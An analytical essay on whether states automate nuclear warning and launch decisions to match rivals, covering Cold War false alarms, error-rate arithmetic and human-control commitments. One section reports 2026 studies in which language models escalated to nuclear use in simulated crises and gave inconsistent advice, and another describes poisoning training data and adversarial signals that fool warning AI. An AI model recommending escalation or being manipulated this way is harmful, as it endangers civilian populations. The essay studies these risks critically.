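The best count of alarms comes from two American senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), whose report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* found that American command posts conferred 147 times about a possible threat to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, or about twice a week. Only four alarms in 1979 and 1980 led to the next stage, a conference that brings in senior officers, and none led to the final stage, which includes the president.

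The most convincing alarm came on 9 November 1979. Screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and silo missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) notes that the display had all the signatures of an all-out attack. Software that simulated one had somehow fed its output into the live display. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA and the Pentagon, wrote that the alarm ended when other warning systems showed no launches.

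On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip at NORAD began replacing zeros with 2s in the routine messages that reported the number of incoming missiles to other command posts. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off. Within minutes officers at all the command posts had dismissed the data because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different posts were seeing different figures. The fault recurred three days later while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

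A machine connected directly to the satellites and radars would have rejected the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. One that relied on NORAD's processed data could easily have accepted the November alarm as real, and would have accepted the June one unless a programmer had specified which numbers were absurd. After June 1980, the Air Force told Strategic Air Command's duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own before alerting the bomber crews. Until then, their instructions had been to alert the crews at any indication of attack, and anyone automating the job in 1979 would probably have copied that rule.

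Comparing sensors helps less when the object they detect is real. On 3 October 1979, a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, a White House aide, took the call at four in the morning and said it made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in a training exercise, and the estimate of where one of them might land was unusual.

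The best-known case of this kind occurred in January 1995, when Russian radar detected a large rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice never reached the radar crew. The alarm reportedly reached Boris Yeltsin's nuclear suitcase before tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Software can track a rocket at least as well as people can, so a machine would also have stopped this alarm if its rule allowed enough time for tracking. But a machine built to respond within the very short flight time of a submarine-launched missile might have acted before tracking was complete.

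Software performed worst in the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes how a satellite warning system reported five American missile launches with the highest level of confidence, sounded a siren and flashed the word "launch" on a red screen. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the odds of a real attack at 50–50 and reported a malfunction. He distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, as Physics Today notes. The alarm also came in a tense year, when the United States was openly planning to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

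An automatic assessment based on the satellites alone would have reported an attack, while one that waited for radar would have stopped the alarm a few minutes later, much as Petrov did. But Podvig notes that Soviet leaders planned to wait for explosions before firing. If Petrov had reported an attack and his superiors had believed him, the result would probably have been a preliminary command, not a launch.

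The command centre of the Soviet Rocket Forces once sent out a preliminary command by mistake, according to Podvig, who cites a book by Valery Yarynich. One missile division carried out the procedures and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the mistake. Because the order was in the correct form, automatic equipment would have carried it out in every division. The harm would still have been limited, because the missiles also needed a launch order.

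A machine with the right rule could have stopped nearly all of these alarms, but designers often learned the right rule from the alarm itself. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, adds that the American alarms might have turned out worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. None did, so the record shows how people handle false alarms in fairly calm conditions.

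### How likely an alarm is to be real

Suppose that the daily chance of a nuclear attack is one in a million, that a warning system detects 99% of attacks, and that it raises one false alarm in 10,000 days. These figures are illustrative. The chance that any given alarm is real is

(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%

The system is accurate by any ordinary standard, but attacks are so rare that false alarms far outnumber real ones. In a million days, or about 2,700 years, it would detect about one real attack and raise about 100 false alarms. A machine that fired at every alarm would start a war by mistake about once every 27 years.

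The American system of 1979–80 was much more prone to false alarms. Alarms reached senior officers roughly once every 150 days. With the same daily chance of attack, only about one such alarm in 7,000 would have been real.

A second sensor changes the result greatly, and so does a crisis. The table assumes that each sensor detects 99% of attacks and that a machine with two sensors acts only if both report an attack.

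| Situation | Daily chance of attack | Daily chance of a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, one sensor | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Peacetime, two sensors with independent errors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 99% |
| Peacetime, two sensors, 1% of errors shared | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000,000 | 49% |
| Crisis, one sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
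| Crisis, one sensor, ten times the false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

Confirmation by an independent second sensor raises the chance that an alarm is real from 1% to 99%. If 1% of the first sensor's false alarms also trigger the second, the chance falls to about 50%. A rocket like the Norwegian one could cause false alarms from both sensors, and so could a fault in the software that combines their data.

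Whether the machine passes the test for matching also depends on the share of errors that the sensors have in common. If that share is 1%, the machine would start a war by mistake about once in 2,700 years, just within the limit of once in 2,500 years for a secure state. If it is 2%, the machine would do so about once in 1,400 years and fail the test. No public estimate is close to precise enough to distinguish 1% from 2%.

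The crisis figures show why a fixed rule is hard to write. An alarm is more likely to be real when war is likely, and a person takes that into account without being told to. With a machine, someone would have to enter the current chance of attack, and would be choosing that number when fear was greatest. Even with the 91% figure, one launch in eleven would be a mistake. If jamming and unusual troop movements produced ten times as many false alarms, half of all launches would be mistakes.

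Horowitz and colleagues point out that a state with a secure second strike can also set its warning system to ignore doubtful alarms, because it loses less by failing to detect an attack.

### When each machine can set off the other

So far the calculation has covered one machine. Now suppose that two rivals each have an automatic system with a 0.1% yearly chance of a wrongful launch, and that a launch by either one sets off the other. The chance that neither fails in a given year is 0.999 × 0.999, so the chance of at least one wrongful launch in 50 years is

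1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If only one side had such a system, the chance of an accident would be 4.9%. Matching the rival therefore almost doubles that chance, and it prevents the president from treating a single missile as a mistake and telephoning Moscow.

Waiting for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter does, gives little protection here, because a wrongful launch by the other side produces real ones.

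Careful engineering on one side does not solve the problem either. If the American machine were ten times safer than its rival's, the 50-year figure would fall only to 5.4%. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about reacting to a false one, which suggests a Chinese system might be the more sensitive of the two.

The two machines could also start a war without malfunctioning, by reacting to each other's precautions. If that added another 0.1% a year, the 50-year risk would be 13.9%. Something like the first step happened in June 1980, when a faulty chip led American bombers to start their engines. When reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see the American alert and respond with their own, an unnamed official answered, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

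To keep the 50-year chance of a wrongful launch below 1%, each machine could fail no more than about once in 10,000 years. No government could verify that by experience, because 95% confidence that the rate is low enough requires about three times that interval without a failure, or 30,000 years. Engineers could test the machines much faster with simulated attacks, but the results would be only as reliable as the simulation.

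### What AI does to the error rate

The standard early assessment, by Horowitz and colleagues in 2019, is more favourable to automation than many later summaries suggest. AI can search far more data than analysts can and pick out unusual activity. It could help operators recognise a false signal, and its speed could give leaders more time to think. Displays could improve too. Petrov's screen showed a missile launch when the satellite had measured only a flash of light, and a display showing a flash would have left the interpretation to him.

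The main obstacle is the lack of data from a real nuclear attack. A system can learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, but it has no examples to show which departures mean war. The problem is worst when the system has to judge a country's intentions before any missile is launched. A country preparing to strike first may look just like one that fears a strike and is preparing to fire on warning. The enormous improvement in AI since 2019 has not supplied the missing examples.

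An enemy can also corrupt the data used to train the system, or feed the system signals designed to fool it. Horowitz and colleagues knew of no complete defence against such signals in 2019, and the evidence Rendall and colleagues cite suggests the problem remains. A hacker might instead attack the surrounding software. An enemy might do any of this to hide a first strike rather than to cause a false launch.

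Bad data can come from a government's own officials. In the late Cold War the KGB ran a computer program called VRYAN, which was meant to show Soviet leaders when the balance of forces had become so bad that they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to submit reports that matched their leaders' suspicions of the United States. The program turned these reports into numbers, and leaders, many of them trained as engineers, may have trusted the numbers more than they would have trusted the reports. A modern system would process such reports faster without making them less biased.

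Podvig raised a different difficulty in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). People normally do not know how an AI system reaches an assessment, so they cannot be sure that it is right. In June 1980 officers could see that the missile counts made no sense. An equally wrong assessment from an AI system, if it were fluent and consistent, would give them fewer signs of the error.

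Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that, for now, the Pentagon is clearly giving AI in nuclear operations a lower priority than AI in planning, intelligence and office work, though work continues on protecting the nuclear command system from hackers. Cybersecurity is a sensible start because better protection could prevent false alarms and does not require the software to judge whether a nuclear attack is real.

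### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In 2026 researchers published several experiments in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, made the decisions in imaginary nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for 21 in all. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At nuclear levels, there was a 5–15% chance that an accident would replace the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

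At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred in only three, and in two of those GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. This result is the most relevant to nuclear warning, because an incoming missile sets a deadline. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference.

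The game's rules encouraged escalation. The side that took the more violent action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The result counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. Using nuclear weapons was therefore a reasonable strategy for winning, so the 95% figure is a poor guide to what a model would advise a real president. The sample is also small, and newer models have replaced all three that were tested.

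*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) avoided the incentive to win by asking models single questions about real countries. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use either conventional or nuclear force.

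The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% and 23% of their answers. The lowest and highest rates both came from Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM respectively. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. All five runs of a model agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% the runs were split between nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues note that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

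Gemini was the most consistent model, giving the same answer in all five runs more often than any other, but it also chose nuclear use most often. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether experts would have been steadier or more restrained. Its multiple-choice format also left out much of what a government would do in a crisis, such as consulting allies or asking for more information.

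Even the language of the question can change a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and launching them won immediately. The events leading up to the final decision were identical in each language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

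None of these experiments asked a model to judge from sensor data whether an attack was real, so they don't supply an accident rate for the test. They are more informative about AI as an adviser. A leader who asked a model whether to retaliate might get a different answer by asking again, adding a sentence about national survival or mentioning a deadline. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues oppose doing so, but both expect such models to influence the analysis that reaches leaders.

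### Whether a person in the loop is a real safeguard

Defenders of automation can reply, as Lowther did, that people make mistakes too. Podvig's doubt about the officer in the bunker also applies to the people who assess warnings, since they may act just as automatically. Examples include the missile division that obeyed the mistaken command and the bomber crews who started their engines in June 1980 because their duty officer had instructions to alert them at any sign of attack.

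Good automation can make this worse. In flight-simulator experiments that Horowitz and colleagues describe, people using a very good but imperfect automated system missed problems it didn't flag, and followed it even when their training pointed to danger. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews made the final decision to fire, but they believed the system's incorrect signals. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

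By the earlier arithmetic, if the warning system raises a false alarm once in 27 years and the people checking it reject 99% of false alarms, a wrongful launch happens about once in 2,700 years. If they reject only half, it happens about once in 55 years. Suppose AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, but operators come to trust the improved system and reject only 90% of its false alarms. The risk then returns to about once in 2,700 years. If they reject only 80%, a wrongful launch happens about once in 1,400 years, and the country is less safe than it was with the old system.

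People can also trust machines too little. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which participants preferred human forecasters even after watching an algorithm do better. An officer who had seen several false alarms might dismiss a real one. For a state that can retaliate hours later, this is less dangerous than trusting a false alarm.

The objection is therefore right that having a human sign the order guarantees very little. But a machine would not necessarily do as well, because people tend to fail independently, unlike copies of the same software. One Soviet division obeyed the mistaken command while the others checked it. If they had all run the same program, they would all have obeyed or all have refused.

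People were useful in these cases because they had access to information that the faulty equipment had not processed. Until June 1980 NORAD could not see what its own computers were sending to the other command posts. It then added a screen that showed the outgoing messages, and an alarm that sounded if one of them reported an attack. Hart and Goldwater also wanted the officers who decide whether an attack is under way to remain separate from those who respond to it. Both measures make people more likely to notice an error, and neither requires a faster launch.

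## Checking whether states have in fact matched their rivals

History can help show whether states match a rival's automation, but not whether they should. A government matches a rival when it learns that the rival has automated a step and automates the same step in response. A government that buys warning computers because they are useful, or because its rival has built more missiles, has not matched the rival's automation, even if both end up with similar equipment.

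### The United States after Perimeter

Perimeter entered service in January 1985, and Blair made it public in 1993, though American intelligence may have known of it sooner. In those eight years the United States gave up several of its own safeguards against decapitation. The Air Force retired its radio rockets and took its bombers off daily alert in 1991, and the last formal delegation of launch authority appears to have ended in 1992.

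The end of the Cold War is enough to explain most of these changes, and American leaders may not have known about Perimeter, so the changes don't show that Washington considered it and chose restraint. The years since 1993 are a better test, because any president could have cited Perimeter as a reason to automate. There is still no public evidence of an American system that can launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. In the 1990s Russia was weak and on fairly good terms with the United States, which may explain why nobody felt pressed to copy Perimeter then. But that cannot explain American policy since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Relations have been hostile in that period, yet the United States has formally promised to keep people in control of nuclear use.

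Two former American officials offer another explanation in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast interview. Chris McGuire, who was the State Department's lead specialist on Russian nuclear forces, says that Russia automated because it does not trust its people to carry out a launch order. He thinks that because the United States does trust its officers, removing human decisions would add substantial risk for very little benefit. His account of Russian motives fits the command rockets, which fire silo missiles without their crews, but fits less well with Yarynich's statement that officers in a bunker make the final decision, since Russia would then be trusting them with the most important step. His argument about the United States would hold whatever Russia's motives were.

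Pranay Vaddi, who directed arms control policy on the National Security Council, adds that the United States could have fed a nuclear war plan into a computer long ago, without any AI. If so, a lack of technology does not explain why the United States kept people involved in the decision.

In the closest thing to imitation in this history, the Soviet Union may have followed the United States. American command rockets became operational in July 1963, and the Soviet decree ordering Perimeter's development came 11 years later. The dates are consistent with Moscow matching Washington in one function, sending the launch order. However, both governments feared that an attack would destroy their communications, so each could have arrived at the same remedy independently.

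### Britain and France

Neither Britain nor France is known to have automated its launch decision, though both have known about Perimeter for at least as long as the public has. Both are much closer to Russia than the United States is, and a missile fired from western Russia could reach either in well under 30 minutes. If shorter warning times drove states to automate, Britain and France should have done so first.

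Britain and France could both leave launch decisions to people. Britain relies entirely on submarines and France mainly on them, and neither has silo missiles that it must fire quickly or lose. Britain also has its letters of last resort in case an attack destroys the government. This is what we would expect from Horowitz's argument about secure second-strike forces.

Other explanations are possible. Britain and France are American allies and may count on American forces to retaliate if their own cannot. They also have much smaller defence budgets, and they keep most details of their command systems secret. Even so, their behaviour is evidence that a short warning time alone does not force a government to automate.

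### China's long delay

China offers the best evidence for matching. The United States has long had satellites and computers that would let a president launch on warning, and this was never much of a secret. China went without this capability for decades, then began building it. A November 2025 Chinese policy paper, quoted by Saalman, lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities China is developing, while repeating its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

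China has automated warning, a step the United States automated decades earlier. The long delay suggests that American warning computers did not compel China to build its own. China more likely acted out of fear of being disarmed, which American software for tracking missile launchers may have increased. If it did, China was reacting to its rival's automation but not matching it, because it automated warning in response to automated surveillance.

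Chinese analysts have also considered responses other than faster launch. In the 2018 report that described the threat from American AI, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng warned that an arms race could force countries to deploy unsafe AI systems. Their warning is close to the American argument that a rival's automation compels a state to automate. Yet for a country whose missiles were in danger, they suggested hardening its silos or deceiving or attacking the enemy's sensors. Attacking sensors would be dangerous in a crisis, but none of these measures lets a machine decide whether to launch.

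Saalman describes a similar American study, a 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The report warned that AI and better sensors could expose American submarines, and it proposed considering missiles on road-mobile launchers. Both the Chinese and American analysts worried about automated searching and looked mainly for ways to keep weapons from being found or destroyed.

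### What Strategic Command is automating

Lowther and McGiffin published their proposal in 2019, and there is no public sign that the government adopted it. In April 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended nearly the opposite. It wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only people can authorise nuclear use, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

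McGuire, who had worked for the commission, suggested such a statement while at the White House in mid-2021. He recalls in the ChinaTalk interview that Pentagon officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would let AI make the decision. The statement went into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, partly, he thinks, because those officials had more pressing concerns. This is one participant's recollection, but it suggests that the officials he dealt with felt no pressure to copy Russia.

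Strategic Command has been much more enthusiastic about using AI for other steps. General Anthony Cotton, who then led it, testified in March 2025 that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". According to Saalman, he also asked for data scientists and computing platforms to help add AI to the nuclear systems. Her survey of possible American uses includes bomber maintenance, management of the warhead stockpile and diagnostics for command equipment.

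Admiral Correll, Cotton's successor, described his plans in written answers for his confirmation, published in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. He wanted to add data from sensors outside the traditional warning network, expecting this to make warnings more accurate. He also described software, "automated and AI-ready", that would show commanders how friendly and enemy forces are using radio frequencies. He opposed taking silo missiles off alert. He agreed that the president should remain the only person who can authorise or end nuclear use.

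In August 2026 Correll told an intelligence technology conference in Tampa that AI could spot patterns that leaders had missed and flag signs of change long before a human analyst would. He also wanted it to support planning and war games, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*. *STRATCOM*, by the journalist Salem, reports that Correll told another meeting that the Pentagon is integrating AI and autonomous systems while it modernises the nuclear forces and their command system.

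Correll does cite Russia and China as reasons for modernising. He wrote to the senators that "we must innovate at a faster pace than our adversaries" and that China's nuclear expansion had increased the need for modern forces. In his opening statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2026, he described the main challenge as deterring several nuclear competitors at once while adapting to rapid technological change.

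In these statements Correll discussed the rivals' weapons and general technical progress. He did not mention Perimeter, or argue that China's early warning counterstrike required a faster American launch. In Tampa he linked the need for better warning to new missiles, including hypersonic gliders and weapons that travel through orbit. Lowther and McGiffin raised the same concern about warning time, but Correll's remedy is to give people better information.

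He also said in Tampa that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly would have a "possibly existential advantage". He was speaking about sensing, analysis, planning, logistics, and command and control. The claim concerns the benefit of being first, and it would apply even if Russia and China automated nothing. In the earlier game tables, it corresponds to a state that gains from automating regardless of what its rival does.

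The claim is plausible for sensing, since a country that learned to find every enemy submarine would have an enormous advantage. It is much less plausible for the launch decision, because a state with safe submarines gains little from speed. Correll did not separate the two, and "command and control" could cover many functions. But he also said that AI would not replace people in key decisions, and that the military should develop it in a way that preserves human judgement and reduces miscalculation.

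Politicians who want a faster build-up have not asked for an automated launch decision either. At the March hearing, the committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, complained that the latest defence strategy lacked urgency about nuclear threats. He pointed out that Russia has autonomous nuclear-powered torpedoes, unlike anything in the American arsenal. He then asked for the new silo missile, the new missile submarine and the nuclear cruise missile, but not for an American version of the torpedo.

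Rivalry probably affects how quickly Strategic Command adopts AI, but the command would be adopting some AI anyway. The Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform has nearly two million users, and Strategic Command's planners and intelligence analysts could find uses for the same tools even without a rival.

### Promises to keep people in control

The official commitments cover different steps:

| Commitment | What people must control | What remains open |
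|---|---|---|
| American nuclear review, 2022 | All actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Which actions are critical |
| Britain and France, 2022 | Versions of the American promise | The same question |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, planning, and sending or carrying out an order |
| American defence act for fiscal year 2025 | "Positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision | How many people, and at which steps |
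| Russia | No public commitment | Every step |

The United States made its promise not to automate the launch decision two years before China joined it in a narrower one, and has kept it even though Russia has made no equivalent promise. This is fairly good evidence against compulsion, because Russia is the one rival widely thought to have automated part of its launch procedure. The evidence would be stronger if the promise had required the United States to give something up, but a government with no plans to automate the decision gives up nothing by promising not to.

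American officials worked for a couple of years to get the Chinese statement. Vaddi considers it a success but would not call it an agreement, because it consists of the same sentence in each government's account of a meeting. China's wording became vaguer again a year later.

American policy may also be less settled than its wording suggests. Saalman notes that the Trump administration published no nuclear review in 2025 and its plan for AI puts competitiveness ahead of regulation. During the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, a spokesperson said that the policy on nuclear weapons had not changed and, according to Vaddi, promised a human in the loop for any decision to use them. The spokesperson left out the 2022 promise to keep people involved in informing the decision, but may have been abbreviating the policy for a short press statement.

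The U.S. Congress put part of the promise into law in Section 1638 of the *FY2025 NDAA*. Under that section, AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the checks that confirm an order is genuine and the requirement for positive human actions. Vaddi thinks this goes further than the earlier statements, because it implies that the officers who carry out an order must also act deliberately. If he is right, a system like Perimeter that fires missiles without their crews would conflict with American policy even if a president had given the order. But the section is a statement of policy and contains no penalties or definitions. A tougher bill, introduced in Congress in 2023, would have barred federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control.

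The promises may also cover less once a war has begun. McGuire insists that a person must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. After that, he expects AI to make many decisions, potentially including some about further nuclear use. Vaddi raises the possibility of a president approving a single plan and leaving autonomous weapons to hit the targets in it, with no separate approval for each strike. He says that no American nuclear delivery system works this way now but that people may see benefits in it in 30 years.

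Russia has made no commitment, so using the automatic mode Khalin describes would not break a promise. This does not prove that Russia has handed the decision to a machine.

### How much the record can prove

The United States, Russia and China have all made their warning systems more automated, and are now adding AI to their planning and intelligence. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, describes this as a race for what the Pentagon calls "decision advantage" and includes the three countries' nuclear command systems in it. The one possible case of automating the launch decision itself is in Russia, and no other state is known to have copied it.

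A likely reason for the difference is that better warning is useful under almost any nuclear policy. Even a government that intends to ride out an attack wants warning so that it can move its leaders and bombers. An automated launch decision helps only in the rare attack that removes everyone with authority to launch but leaves the machine working. Because governments had good reasons of their own to want automated warning, its spread is weak evidence that rivals compelled them to adopt it.

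The absence of imitators in the launch decision is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that learning about Perimeter gave the American, British, French and Chinese governments each a 90% chance of automating their own launch decision, and that outsiders would have discovered half of any such systems by now. Each government would then have a 45% chance of being a known imitator. The chance of knowing about none would be

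0.55⁴ ≈ 9%

The present record would therefore be surprising if Perimeter had nearly forced other states to follow. If it gave each government a 50% chance of following, the probability of this record would be 0.75⁴, or about 32%, so the record could hardly rule out that weaker effect. The United States, Britain and France also share intelligence and much of their nuclear policy. Treating them as one case raises the probability of the record to about 30% if Perimeter nearly forced others to follow, and to about 56% if it gave each a 50% chance of following.

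The share of such systems that would stay hidden may be higher than the assumed half. Perimeter stayed secret for eight years, and Eisenhower's instructions delegating nuclear authority stayed secret for more than two decades. If the United States had secretly automated its launch decision after 2019, historians might not find out until the 2040s. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret even though a government that wants such a system to deter attack has a reason to reveal it.

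A more basic problem is that, if Yarynich was right, Perimeter left the launch decision to officers, so other states had no automated decision to match. Khalin's claim about an automatic mode dates only from 2026, and Danwatch's investigation appeared that September. An American response could take years to design and longer to become public. The record therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how states react to a backup system for sending orders, but very little about how they would react to a rival known to have left the decision to a machine.

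### Losing choices without deciding to match

A government could keep every promise in the table and still give its leaders less real choice. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. Kimball worries that, at that stage, an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a list of responses that leaves out more creative options. Leaders under stress may also over-trust the machine.

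Suppose software displays a warning of an attack with 95% confidence, three options for a retaliatory strike and eight minutes left to decide. The president chooses one of the three. That would satisfy the statement by Biden and Xi, and if an officer had approved the display, it might also satisfy the broader American promise. But the president would have relied on the software for the belief that the attack was real, the possible replies and the deadline. A president who had also seen the option of waiting for the first explosion, or a note that no radar had confirmed the satellite data, might have chosen differently.

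A state could come to depend on automation without anyone deciding to match a rival. One office might buy software to merge sensor data and another might buy a program to draft options, each for sensible reasons. Correll wants new tools to become capabilities that "a commander refuses to deploy without". Commanders who depend on a tool that much will find it hard to ignore when its output looks wrong, and staff who have stopped practising the slower method may be unable to take over. Rivalry could make this worse even if the state copies no particular system. If officials believe that the first country to master AI gains an existential advantage, they will be tempted to spend less time on testing.

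The same software could also give a leader more options. Vaddi argues that faster detection and analysis might give a president more time, including time to consider riding out the attack. If software cut three minutes from assessment, a president who now has ten minutes to decide would have 13, unless planners used the extra time for more analysis and briefings. McGuire expects AI to be very useful for early warning, so he considers a ban on AI throughout the command system a serious mistake.

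General promises of human control do not show whether a state has matched its rival's automation. Kimball proposes regular reports on how militaries use AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for international agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Auditors could check whether the president's display always includes the option of waiting, whether officers can see each sensor's report separately, and how often crews practise with the software switched off. The United States could run all these checks in its own command posts without Russian or Chinese cooperation.
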